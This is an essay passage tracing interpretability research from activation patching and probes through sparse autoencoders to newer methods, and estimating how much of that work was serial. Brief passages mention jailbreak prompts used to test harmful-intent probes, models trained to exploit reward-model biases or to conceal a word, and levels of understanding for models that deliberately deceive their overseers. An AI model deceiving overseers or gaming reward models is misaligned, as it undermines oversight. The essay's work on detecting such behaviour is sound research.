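While some researchers moved from image circuits to attribution graphs, others studied the same kinds of model with tools from statistics and ordinary machine learning. The more they could learn this way, the less we can infer from the length of the chain about how long interpretability has to take.

### Copying activations between two runs

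Activation patching tests whether a part of a model matters to its answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second answer moves towards the first, the copied activation carries information the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues patched SAE features in 2023, but the method works equally well with a neuron, an attention head or the output of a whole layer.

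The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues explained it with a medical example in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

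In a language model, the prompt takes the place of the drug and a neuron takes the place of the aspirin. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 using prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

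13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

The indirect effect through one neuron is the change in the model's output when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron is given the activation it had with "man". The direct effect is the change when the word is replaced but the neuron is held at its old value. Much of the gender bias ran through a small number of neurons and heads. The approach suits neural networks better than medicine in one respect, because researchers can run the same sentence through a model with and without a change, but can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without the drug.

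This work appeared a month after *Zoom In* and took its method from causal inference. Its main outside input was GPT-2.

### Where a model recalls a fact

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model should continue with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the part of GPT-2 XL, a version with 1.5 billion parameters, that supplies such answers. They ran each prompt three times. In the first run they recorded every activation. In the second they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run. The effect of that activation is

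P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. This was more surprising than an effect just before the answer, because the token comes much earlier in the sentence. At that token, restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. When the team froze the MLP layers in their noisy state, restoring the lowest layers stopped helping, which suggests that the lowest layers had acted through the MLP layers above them.

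Meng and colleagues then tried to change a fact by editing a single MLP layer. They treated the layer's second weight matrix W as a memory in which a vector k, standing for the subject, retrieves a vector v, standing for what the model knows about it:

W k ≈ v

Meng and colleagues searched for a new vector v that would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, then altered the weight matrix W just enough to output v while disturbing other memories as little as possible. On a test set of 10,000 facts, these edits produced the intended answer 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so the edit's success doesn't by itself show special insight. It also shows only that a middle layer can hold a fact, not that the original fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues guessed that any of the middle MLP layers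 would work.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" took its tracing method from Vig's work. Its picture of MLP layers came partly from Geva and colleagues, whose key-value memories it adapted using a model of memory from 1972. It cited the transformer-circuits framework, then two months old, because the framework's account of attention as a way of copying information agreed with its own, but its method would have been the same without the framework.

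### Who got the drink?

The most detailed result from patching concerns a simple task with two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average difference of 3.56 between the logits of the two names. At that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

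Ordinary patching cannot show whether a head affects the answer directly or through a later head, because everything after the patch changes. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which copies an activation only along chosen connections and holds the other heads fixed. They took the copied activations from matching sentences with three unrelated names. They started from the output and worked backwards, checking at each stage which earlier heads affected the ones they had just found.

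Three heads near the end of the model, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Four other heads steer the name movers away from "John". These four depend on heads that detect the second "John" and pass on the position of the first. Two of those attend directly from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". The whole circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

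When the team replaced the output of every other head with an average value, the circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference. But a circuit can pass that test and still leave out much of what the model does. When they disabled the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because eight backup heads took over. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found a set that made them differ by 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit also does not explain the MLP layers, which the model needs for the task.

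The explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name appears twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They admitted that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

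Wang and colleagues borrowed more from the transformer-circuits papers than Meng's group had. They used the OV matrix to check that name movers copy names in general. They also recognised the induction heads from Elhage and colleagues' description and confirmed them with Olsson and colleagues' test on repeated random tokens. Those parts of the explanation have a component dependence on those papers. The search generalised Vig's method and would have found the same heads without them, though the team would have had to work out for themselves what an induction head does. They treated whole heads as the parts of a circuit, so they needed no theory of superposition or dictionary of features. Their paper came out a month before the first report on SAEs in language models.

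### Probes

A linear probe is older and simpler still. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the activations h from one layer of a trained network and fitted a separate classifier to predict a label from them:

prediction = softmax(W h + b)

Training changes only the probe's parameters, W and b, so the probe measures the network without affecting it. The pair compared it to a thermometer. In ResNet-50, an image network, a probe on the input pixels misclassified 99 percent of images. The error fell almost steadily from layer to layer, to 31 percent at the last one they probed.

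A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Alain and Bengio saw a hint of this in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Even before training, its layers, with random weights, reduced a probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. Vig and colleagues cited this weakness of probes as a reason to turn to causal methods. But the weakness may not matter if the aim is to detect something, such as a user's intention to do harm, provided the probe keeps working on new cases.

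### Probes against SAEs

Probing is a fair and rather demanding test of SAEs. If SAE features are close to the concepts a model uses, a classifier trained on a few of them should do better than one trained on raw activations, at least when training examples are scarce or misleading.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, DeepMind's public SAEs and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to those.

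"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has the standard methods. For each of 113 tasks, the study selected the method that did best on validation examples and scored it on separate test examples, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. When data were plentiful, an SAE probe was selected on 14 tasks, yet including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because the method that does best on validation examples may do worse than another method on test examples.

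Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs under harder conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels, and on average SAEs brought no improvement in any of these settings. On eight tasks, they tested with text unlike the training text, for example in another language, and plain logistic regression usually generalised better. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results repeatedly misled them and vanished once they found a strong baseline.

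DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built those SAEs, ran its own test at about the same time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training set. A linear probe scored 0.999, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. About twenty features could, and they also did well on similar prompts but noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

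Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when the prompts resembled the training set, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs were poor or whether harmful intent isn't made of a few simple concepts.

In early 2025, around the time Anthropic published its attribution graphs, the team decided to give basic SAE research lower priority because it thought the field had probably invested too much in it. The team based this decision on similar results from several other groups as well as its own, which it said would not have been enough alone. It also doubted that transcoders would transform interpretability. It kept SAEs as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour and did not call them useless.

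Another negative result concerned steering. Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025) reported, in the words of its subtitle, that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" (SAEs). Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebutted this, finding that SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, if researchers chose and labelled the features better. Their procedure is supervised, however, so it needs examples of the concept in advance. Much of the appeal of SAEs had been that they could do without such examples.

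### Features from random networks

A more basic worry is that SAEs find tidy features in networks that have learned nothing. Anthropic's 2023 test with shuffled weights had already shown this for a one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended it to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on trained models and on copies with random weights, and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. The language model then used each description to judge which words in new passages had activated the feature. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

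The descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, while the control behaved quite differently. Heap and colleagues suggested that the order comes partly from the text. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. A random layer with weights W turns it into

W x = (W D) z

which is still a sparse sum with the same z, but with new directions. An SAE can recover such a sum even though the network has computed nothing of interest. In a small demonstration, a layer with a ReLU also preserved the sparse structure.

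Features in the trained models' later layers did, however, respond to a greater variety of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while features from random models mostly responded to one word or a few. The SAEs had therefore picked up some of what training adds, but the usual scores did not measure it.

SAEs also did poorly on artificial data with known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them. Sharkey's team had recovered nearly all the features in its own artificial data in 2022, so success must depend heavily on how researchers construct the test, and nobody knows which construction is closer to a real model.

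### The case for unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs by arguing that the negative results come from tasks, such as probing and steering, in which researchers already know the concept they want. In other tasks, researchers are looking for a concept they haven't thought of, so they can't train a probe for it. For example, an auditor may want to know what is biasing a model's decisions, or a medical researcher may want to find an unsuspected property of patient records that predicts illness.

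DeepMind's experience supports this to some extent. While building their dataset, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected this before the comparison, so the winning linear probe had benefited from the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages where it responded most strongly.

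The distinction is valid and matters for safety, since the most worrying behaviour may be the kind that nobody expects. Discovering unknown concepts is also harder to test than detecting known ones, because researchers can score a detector but can't count the concepts that a discovery method missed.

### Newer methods without dictionaries

Since 2025 several groups have tried to understand models without SAEs or transcoders. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) returns to the idea, from *Zoom In*, of training a model to be understandable in the first place. The researchers forced most of the weights to zero during training, so that each part of the model connected to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed everything the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted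 text about equally well. Removing just these circuits badly damaged performance, which shows that the model relied on them.

The circuits consist of the model's own units, so the method doesn't use an SAE or a transcoder. OpenAI limited the connections, whereas Anthropic's earlier attempts to train clean neurons had limited how many neurons were active. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. The drawback is that the method requires training a new model. OpenAI's researchers tried to address this by training the sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model.

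Parameter decomposition works on existing models but divides up their weights instead of their activations. It writes a network's weights as a sum

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

and trains the components P so that they add up to the original, each is simple, and only a few matter for any one input. The first version, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), was slow and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it more practical. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, they restricted each component to reading one direction and writing one direction, and trained a function to estimate how much each component matters for a given input.

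This method doesn't use SAEs or transcoders either. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), it also makes fewer assumptions about the form of a model's computations. A transcoder replaces a layer with something of a different design, but any combination of the method's components is a set of weights that the original model could have had. So far, published tests have used fairly small models.

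Another approach is to train a language model to read activations and describe them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put one model's activations into another, without an SAE or transcoder in between, and asked the second model questions about them in plain English. In one test, the first model had learned to play a game in which it gets the user to guess the word "tree" but never says the word itself. The second model named both the game and the word.

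The second model's answers are hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the second model may be reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that text, as a person who had read the conversation could. Its answers would then reveal nothing about the first model beyond what could be learned from the text.

Anthropic itself has also published a method that builds no dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, appeared in July 2026 and improves on the logit lens, which often gives nonsense in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this by measuring how small changes at a layer affect the final layer, now or later in the text:

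J = average of (change in final activation / change in activation at this layer)

J is an average over 1,000 prompts, so that it captures what an activation usually makes the model likely to say. Multiplying an activation by J and then by W_U gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. If J leaves its input unchanged, this method is the same as the logit lens.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting after being told to work out 3² − 2 silently. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number appeared in the output. To test cause and effect, the team asked Claude to think of a sport and swapped the lens's direction for soccer with the one for rugby. Claude answered "Rugby" instead of "Soccer".

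They repeated such swaps with fuller representations of each concept. They split each representation into a part made from a few of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

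Gurnee and colleagues construct the lens without an SAE or a transcoder, though they use the theory of superposition to describe what it finds and mention SAE features as one kind of direction it can help interpret. The lens weakens the claim that discovering unknown concepts requires a dictionary, because nobody has to supply examples of a concept before the lens can show it. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed the words "reward" and "bias". But the basic version covers only concepts named by a single token, and it cannot describe over 90 percent of the variation in the model's activations.

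### How independent were they?

The work on facts and indirect objects is the best evidence that useful results did not depend on the whole chain, because it came before SAEs were in use on language models. It required trained transformers, a method from statistics and, in Wang's case, some knowledge of induction heads. Probes required even less. The 2025 tests suggest that detecting a concept people can already name and label required nothing from after 2016 except the models themselves.

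The newer methods are weaker evidence, since their developers had years of work on features and SAEs to learn from. Sharkey and Braun helped write the first report on SAEs in language models before turning to weight decomposition, and they presented the new approach as a remedy for problems with existing methods. None of these methods uses an SAE, but some may still depend on SAEs for their motivation, because researchers had to build and test dictionaries to learn what was wrong with them.

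## The five links compared, and how short the chain could have been

The line of work from image circuits to attribution graphs consists of six results, connected by five links. For each link, the table shows when the later result appeared and how it depended on the earlier one.

| Link | Later result | Months between | Dependence | Parts existed by | Outside input awaited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
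| Image circuits to transformer circuits | December 2021 | 21 | Motivating | 2018 or 2019 | Transformers (2017); larger language models for the study of induction heads across sizes |
| Transformer circuits to the theory of superposition | September 2022 | 9 | Motivating | 2020 | None |
| Theory of superposition to SAEs | October 2023 | 13 | Motivating | 2021 at the latest | None, though language models saved labour on labels |
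| SAEs to SAEs on commercial models | May 2024 | 8 | Component | October 2023 | Commercial models and computing power, mostly available by 2023 |
| SAEs on commercial models to attribution graphs | March 2025 | 10 | Motivating | October 2023, or December 2021 with neurons in place of features | None for small models |

The rounded gaps add up to 61 months, but the real interval is just over 60. "Parts existed by" gives the date when someone could have started the work, and finishing it would have taken many more months.

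Only the step from a one-layer model to commercial models used the previous result as a component. Waiting for outside inputs also explains little of the delay, because transformers and public language models already existed in March 2020.

The gaps are a rough guide to how long the research took. During the longest one, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI and helped to start Anthropic, which must have taken some time away from research. Publication also lags behind the work. Olah and colleagues note that he had presented the essay's ideas in a 2019 keynote talk, so the chain would be several months longer if it started from that talk.

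### The dependency graph

A dependency graph draws each result as a point and each dependence as an arrow. With only the component dependences drawn in, and a few results from outside the table added, the arrows are:

- feature visualization (2017) → image circuits (2020)
- the idea of superposition (by 2018) → the toy models (2022)
- transformer algebra (2021) → induction heads in larger models (2022)
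- transformer algebra (2021) → attribution graphs (2025)
- SAEs (2023) → SAEs on commercial models (2024)
- SAEs (2023) → transcoders (2024) → attribution graphs (2025)

The longest path runs from SAEs through transcoders to attribution graphs. It has two arrows and took 17 months, from October 2023 to March 2025. Researchers can partly replace even this path by drawing a cruder graph from neurons.

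The link from the transformer algebra to attribution graphs spans a longer period, 39 months, but the algebra was available throughout, so nobody had to wait for it. Elhage and colleagues had even frozen attention in one of their own experiments to measure how much the paths through several heads contributed.

If we also count the motivating dependences, we recover the familiar history, in which each result leads to the next. These dependences are easy to underrate. Olah and colleagues point out that microscopes seem to have been neglected for around fifty years before Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings of what he had seen through one, made people take them seriously. Scientists had the instrument all that time but lacked a reason to use it.

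### A tree drawn in advance

A graph drawn afterwards can be fitted to what happened, so it helps to compare it with one drawn beforehand. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) set out eight levels of progress and what he expected each to require. He wrote it after the study of induction heads and before the theory of superposition.

His main distinction is between best-case and worst-case understanding. Best-case understanding concerns a part the researcher has picked, as in "Is this neuron a cat detector?" Worst-case understanding concerns the whole model, as in "Is there a cat detector anywhere in it?" Safety mostly requires worst-case understanding, because showing that one part is harmless doesn't show that the others are.

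Levels 1 to 3 are best-case. At level 1, researchers understand most of the important parts of a finished model, and at level 2 they also understand how training produced them. Level 3 requires tools that stay accurate when developers train a model to get a particular result from those tools. If such a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the result changes, the model must really have stopped caring about them.

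Levels 4 to 6 require the same abilities in the worst case, for models that are not trying to hide anything. Levels 7 and 8 cover models that deliberately deceive their overseers. Researchers can detect the deception as it develops at level 7, and can also train it away at level 8.

An arrow in the tree means that the higher level requires the lower one, though the lower one may not be enough. For example, level 2 requires level 1 because nobody can explain how a model changed without understanding it at some point in its training.

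Almost the whole chain from 2020 to 2025 fits inside level 1, so the tree does not predict the order of the chain's links. Hubinger acknowledged in a footnote that each level could probably have its own tech tree. He did predict that scale was the only obstacle to existing circuits research at level 1. He thought that for a few very important models, it might be enough to have more researchers apply the techniques of the time.

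Hubinger's view was probably too optimistic. More people using the same techniques would have explained more attention heads and then run into the confusing MLP neurons that had already stopped Elhage and colleagues. The 2026 results with neuron-based graphs give his view some support, but they relied on attribution methods that nobody had applied to language models in this way in 2022.

He was right that understanding any model quickly would require substantial automation. SAEs automated the search for features, and language models later wrote most of their labels.

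The tree looks more serial than the history does, largely because its arrows connect finished levels. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* warns that the dependencies "won't truly be clean", since researchers will solve parts of different levels in different orders. For example, it counts the study of how induction heads form as progress on level 2, although level 1 was far from complete. Researchers could start that study once they knew what one kind of head did. The paper also suggests that the search for where GPT-2 stores facts may count as early work on level 4. Counting levels would therefore probably overestimate serial time.

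In another respect, the tree may make the work look too short. One reader objected that it leaves out changes in the leading models. A field could reach a high level on small image networks and then have to start again on language models. The link from image circuits to transformer circuits came close to this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach needed to be "significantly rethought" for language models.

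### How much time more people could have saved

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a larger field could have shortened the 60 months:

T = S + P / n^λ

T is the number of months the work would have taken. S is the number of months that no number of extra staff could have saved, like the long chunks in Soares's toy model. P is the rest of the 60 months, and n is how many times larger the staff would have been. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and is lower the more effort people waste by duplicating each other's work. With the actual staff, n is 1 and T is 60.

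Suppose the field had been ten times larger throughout, with about 100 people working on circuits in 2020 and perhaps 500 in the whole field by April 2024. If λ is 1, they do the shareable work ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they do it √10 times as fast, or about 3.2 times. With S at 20 months, the two results are

20 + 40/10 = 24

20 + 40/3.2 ≈ 33

and for other values of S they are:

| S | P | T if λ = 1 | T if λ = 0.5 |
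|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 40 months | 24 months | 33 months |
| 30 months | 30 months | 33 months | 39 months |
| 40 months | 20 months | 42 months | 46 months |

Counting from March 2020, attribution graphs would have appeared between March 2022 and January 2024. They would have been graphs of models that existed by then, since even with more staff, researchers could not have graphed Claude 3.5 Haiku before Anthropic trained it.

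S matters more than λ here. Raising S from 20 to 40 months adds 18 months to the result when λ is 1, and about 14 when λ is 0.5. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 adds about 9 months when S is 20, and about 4 when S is 40. Further hiring also saves less time as the work it can speed up shrinks. With S at 20 and λ at 1, going from ten times the staff to a hundred times saves less than four more months.

Nobody has measured λ for interpretability. OpenAI's small team scaled SAEs almost as quickly as Anthropic's larger one, but that could reflect a low λ, a high S or different starting dates.

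The formula is also too generous when n is very large, because it allows every doubling of staff to cut the shareable time by the same proportion. Trammell criticises economists' standard growth models for this assumption, because he thinks the number of people who can usefully work at once has a ceiling at any given time. If the interpretability field of 2020 could have made good use of only four times its staff, then with S at 20 and λ at 1 the work would have taken

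20 + 40/4 = 30 months

however many more people joined.

Trammell suggests an experiment that could measure such limits. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. They would need to separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of easy improvements running out. The result might not hold for interpretability, where people often disagree about what counts as progress.

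### Choosing a value for S

S is a judgement, but the history limits the plausible range. A low estimate counts only the longest path of component dependences. Anthropic needed about a year of trial and error to get SAEs working on a language model, and going straight from there to attribution graphs would have taken perhaps another 11 months, for a total of about 23 months. More engineers could have shared some of that work, so 20 months is a reasonable low estimate.

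This estimate assumes that somebody would have started on SAEs in March 2020. The parts already existed, since BERT was released in 2018 and researchers had already applied sparse coding to word vectors. But that person would have had to want a complete list of a model's features without a theory of superposition or a failed attempt to read a transformer's neurons to prompt the idea.

A high estimate treats every motive as something the field had to acquire in order. It adds the year of conversation and experiment behind the transformer framework, plus up to nine months for the theory of superposition:

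12 + 9 + 12 + 11 = 44

Again, some of this work was shareable. The nine months are also an upper limit, because the same group published its work on induction heads and SoLU during that time. Subtracting a few months for these two reasons leaves about 40 months. Neither estimate includes SAEs on commercial models, because attribution graphs didn't need them.

Several findings support the lower estimates of the chain's length. Yun and colleagues had a working dictionary for BERT in March 2021, before the transformer framework or the theory of superposition existed. Outside researchers reproduced the toy models with little trouble. Groups used activation patching, and no dictionary, to find where GPT-2 recalls facts and how it picks the right name in a sentence.

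Other findings support the high end of the range. Fixes for dead features worked on small models and failed on larger ones, so each new size required another round of tests. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had spent "quite some time" looking for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working, and had found nothing satisfactory. Without such a measure, people had to examine features at the end of every round before they could plan the next.

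S seems most likely to be near 30. It could be 20 only if a researcher in 2020 already had every motive that the real field took years to acquire. It could be 40 only if a field ten times larger would not have come across any of those motives sooner, which is hard to believe given that Yun's group had found one of the methods by another route.

### Where the estimate could go wrong

Olah's group produced all six results, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. A single group tends to finish one project before it turns fully to the next, so its papers would form a sequence even if none depended on another. The order may therefore reflect the group's agenda more than the subject. Others worked in a different order, such as Marks and colleagues, who drew feature circuits before anyone had published SAEs for a commercial model. This is reason to suspect that the true S is lower than the sequence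 of papers suggests.

The choice of these six results also makes the history look straighter than it was. The group's index of its work, the Transformer Circuits Thread, includes much research in other directions. In March 2023, the group investigated why individual coordinates in the residual stream seem to have special significance when mathematically they shouldn't. It provisionally attributed this to a detail of Adam, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Another study examined how small models memorize their training data. If either study had led to a breakthrough, it would now be counted as part of the "main line".

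Failures are even harder to see. Bricken and colleagues gave their failed attempt to build models without superposition only a short section in a paper about something that worked. They also tried standard dictionary learning methods, which had serious problems with overfitting (matching the training sample too closely to work well on new data). Other groups have presumably abandoned projects without writing about them. A larger field could have tried many of these ideas at the same time, so the wasted effort belongs mostly in P. But some failures show researchers what to try next. Those belong in S, and leaving them out probably understates it.

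Hindsight has the same effect, because the 2020 proposal by Olah and colleagues to "unfold" polysemantic neurons into pure features now reads like a description of an SAE. The existing research that their essay pointed to, on separating mixed factors, was a poor fit. As Bricken and colleagues later explained, it typically looks for as many factors as the representation has dimensions, while superposition means that there are more. A reader who followed the essay's advice in 2020 would have spent months on unsuitable methods, even though sparse coding was already available in another literature.

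Five links are also a very small sample, and some of the verdicts on them were close. The most doubtful verdict is that the theory of superposition only motivated the work on SAEs. If SAEs needed the theory as a premise, the longest path of component dependences would grow from 23 months to as much as 32. The estimate with ten times the staff and λ at 1 would rise from about 27 months to about 35.

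## What a late, well-funded push could and could not shorten

If the estimates from the five links are roughly right, a field ten times larger could have done five years of interpretability research in a little over half the time. In a late push, the same extra people would all arrive at once and have to learn the subject, but they would have better models to study, and AI systems might do much of the work.

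### Whether researchers stack

Soares, whose toy model separated serial from parallelizable work, also doubted that strong alignment researchers "stack", meaning that four times as many would finish a job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new person capable of leading research set off in a new direction. The research programmes of two leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, did not help each other, and the arrival of a third, John Wentworth, sped up neither. Soares thought that assistants and good support might double one leader's speed. He had tried several ways of getting leaders to pursue the same direction, and all had failed.

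He gave a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. In that case the answer arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. Real approaches differ in length, so extra leaders make it likelier that somebody has picked a short one. Suppose the lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 50 years. If n leaders start together, the shortest approach takes on average

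10 + 40 / (n + 1)

years. One leader needs 30 years, three need 20, nine need 14 and thirty-nine need 11. No number of leaders gets below 10. One reader made a similar point about the value of results. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, the best of many attempts improves almost in proportion to the number of attempts, but each attempt still needs its minimum time.

Interpretability researchers have added to one another's work quite well once they shared a method. Cunningham's team started from Sharkey's recipe for SAEs, OpenAI took training techniques from Anthropic, and Ameisen and colleagues built on transcoders that other people had developed. Before that, the field was more like what Soares described. Four people worked out the transformer framework over about a year, while Yun's group, which had its own approach to studying transformers, neither helped them nor got help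 from them. Sharkey and Braun later left SAEs for parameter decomposition just as large companies were putting more people onto SAEs.

Some readers thought researchers failed to build on each other's work because of habits that a push could change. One thought that alignment researchers on internet forums enjoyed inventing their own formalisms, whereas academics can't publish unless they build on earlier work. Another, who had worked in both universities and industry, thought that research groups undervalued good managers. He also guessed that the chance of two competent researchers sharing an outlook, getting on well and making each other more productive was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. He proposed funding a hundred or a thousand small mixed teams and expecting about one in a hundred to succeed. A well-funded late push could pay for those teams if it could find the people to staff them.

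### How long new concepts take to spread

People can't build on a concept until they have absorbed it. A reader who agreed with Soares wrote that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature. In his account, the founders' ideas attract young researchers, who spend the first 20 to 30 years adding details before anyone makes a serious criticism. He knew of no case in which people had sped this up.

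Interpretability researchers took up new ideas quickly. Sharkey's team published its first results on sparse autoencoders about three months after "Toy Models of Superposition". Marks and colleagues published feature circuits five months after Anthropic's dictionary for a one-layer model, and Wang and colleagues were using induction heads to explain behavior in GPT-2 within a year of their first description. These researchers were already close to the field, though, and newcomers would presumably take longer.

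Researchers were slower to question their shared beliefs. Most gave up on neurons after 2021, and two papers showed only in 2026 that circuits made of neurons can compete with circuits made of learned features. A late push is especially vulnerable to this delay, because newcomers learn whatever researchers in the field believe at the time. A programme that hired a thousand people in early 2024 would probably have put most of them to work on SAEs, a year before DeepMind's team concluded that the field had already invested too much in them. A bigger field would also contain more sceptics, but they would have to persuade people whose jobs depended on the existing plan.

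Five years is too short to test the claim about generations. Olah led the main line of work throughout, and nobody can yet tell whether further progress depends on younger researchers with a different starting point.

### The wartime objection

The reader who objected that engineering is less serial than theory pointed to how quickly technology advances in wartime. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that Soares's examples came from theory because alignment was not yet an engineering problem. He said nobody knew, even in principle, what solving it would involve. He thought that once somebody had invented a framework, huge numbers of engineers could work in parallel to implement it, improve it in small steps and raise scores on established measures.

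The two positions are compatible, and the history of SAEs fits both. Once Anthropic had a recipe that worked on one layer, three companies scaled it to large models within ten months. Before then, extra engineers would have had little to build. The engineering phase ended with questions that engineers couldn't answer, such as how to tell whether a dictionary has found the right features when nobody knows what the right features are. Work on attribution graphs then raised another, which was how to explain why an attention head attends where it does. Interpretability seems to alternate between engineering and developing new ideas, so a late push would probably go very fast for several months at a time and then stall until someone had the next idea.

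The same reader also objected that giving priority to serial work assumes someone knows which work is serial and which of it matters, and people often learn this from parallel work. The history supports him on this point. Nelson Elhage's observations of individual neurons helped his colleagues see the residual stream as a channel for information, and the failure to make sense of most MLP neurons made the theory of superposition urgent. Mass observation can therefore shorten the serial part by giving researchers reasons to pursue it sooner, but only if it happens early enough for someone to act on the findings. This is a reason to fund it before the last few years.

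### Better models to study

Soares attributed the best-known argument for waiting to an imaginary colleague at an AI company. The colleague says that when dangerous AI is close, few calendar years will remain but far more researcher-years, because leading scientists will take an interest, companies will have money at stake, and everyone will have a real artificial mind to examine. Soares answered that even if all this happened, it would help only if alignment needed little serial work. He argued that if researchers had to rebuild their basic concepts three times, they were unlikely to do it in five years, however large the field became.

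Another reader thought the colleague had a point about interpretability, because a model may need some minimum ability before there is anything clear to find in it. The filters that a shallow network learns from handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those of a deep network trained on photographs are mostly understandable. Anthropic similarly found digit recognisers no easier than language models when it tried dictionary learning on them.

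In the cases from 2020 to 2025, large models were most useful for studying how large models themselves behave. Olsson and colleagues needed models of up to 13 billion parameters to see whether induction heads mattered across model sizes, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in a commercial model. Small models were nearly always enough for developing methods. SAEs, transcoders and attribution graphs all worked on models that a university could have trained or downloaded, so waiting for larger models would have delayed these methods without improving them much.

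By 2026, researchers no longer had to wait for good models. The Indian Express quotes Amodei calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

### Amodei's forecast and the 2027 goal

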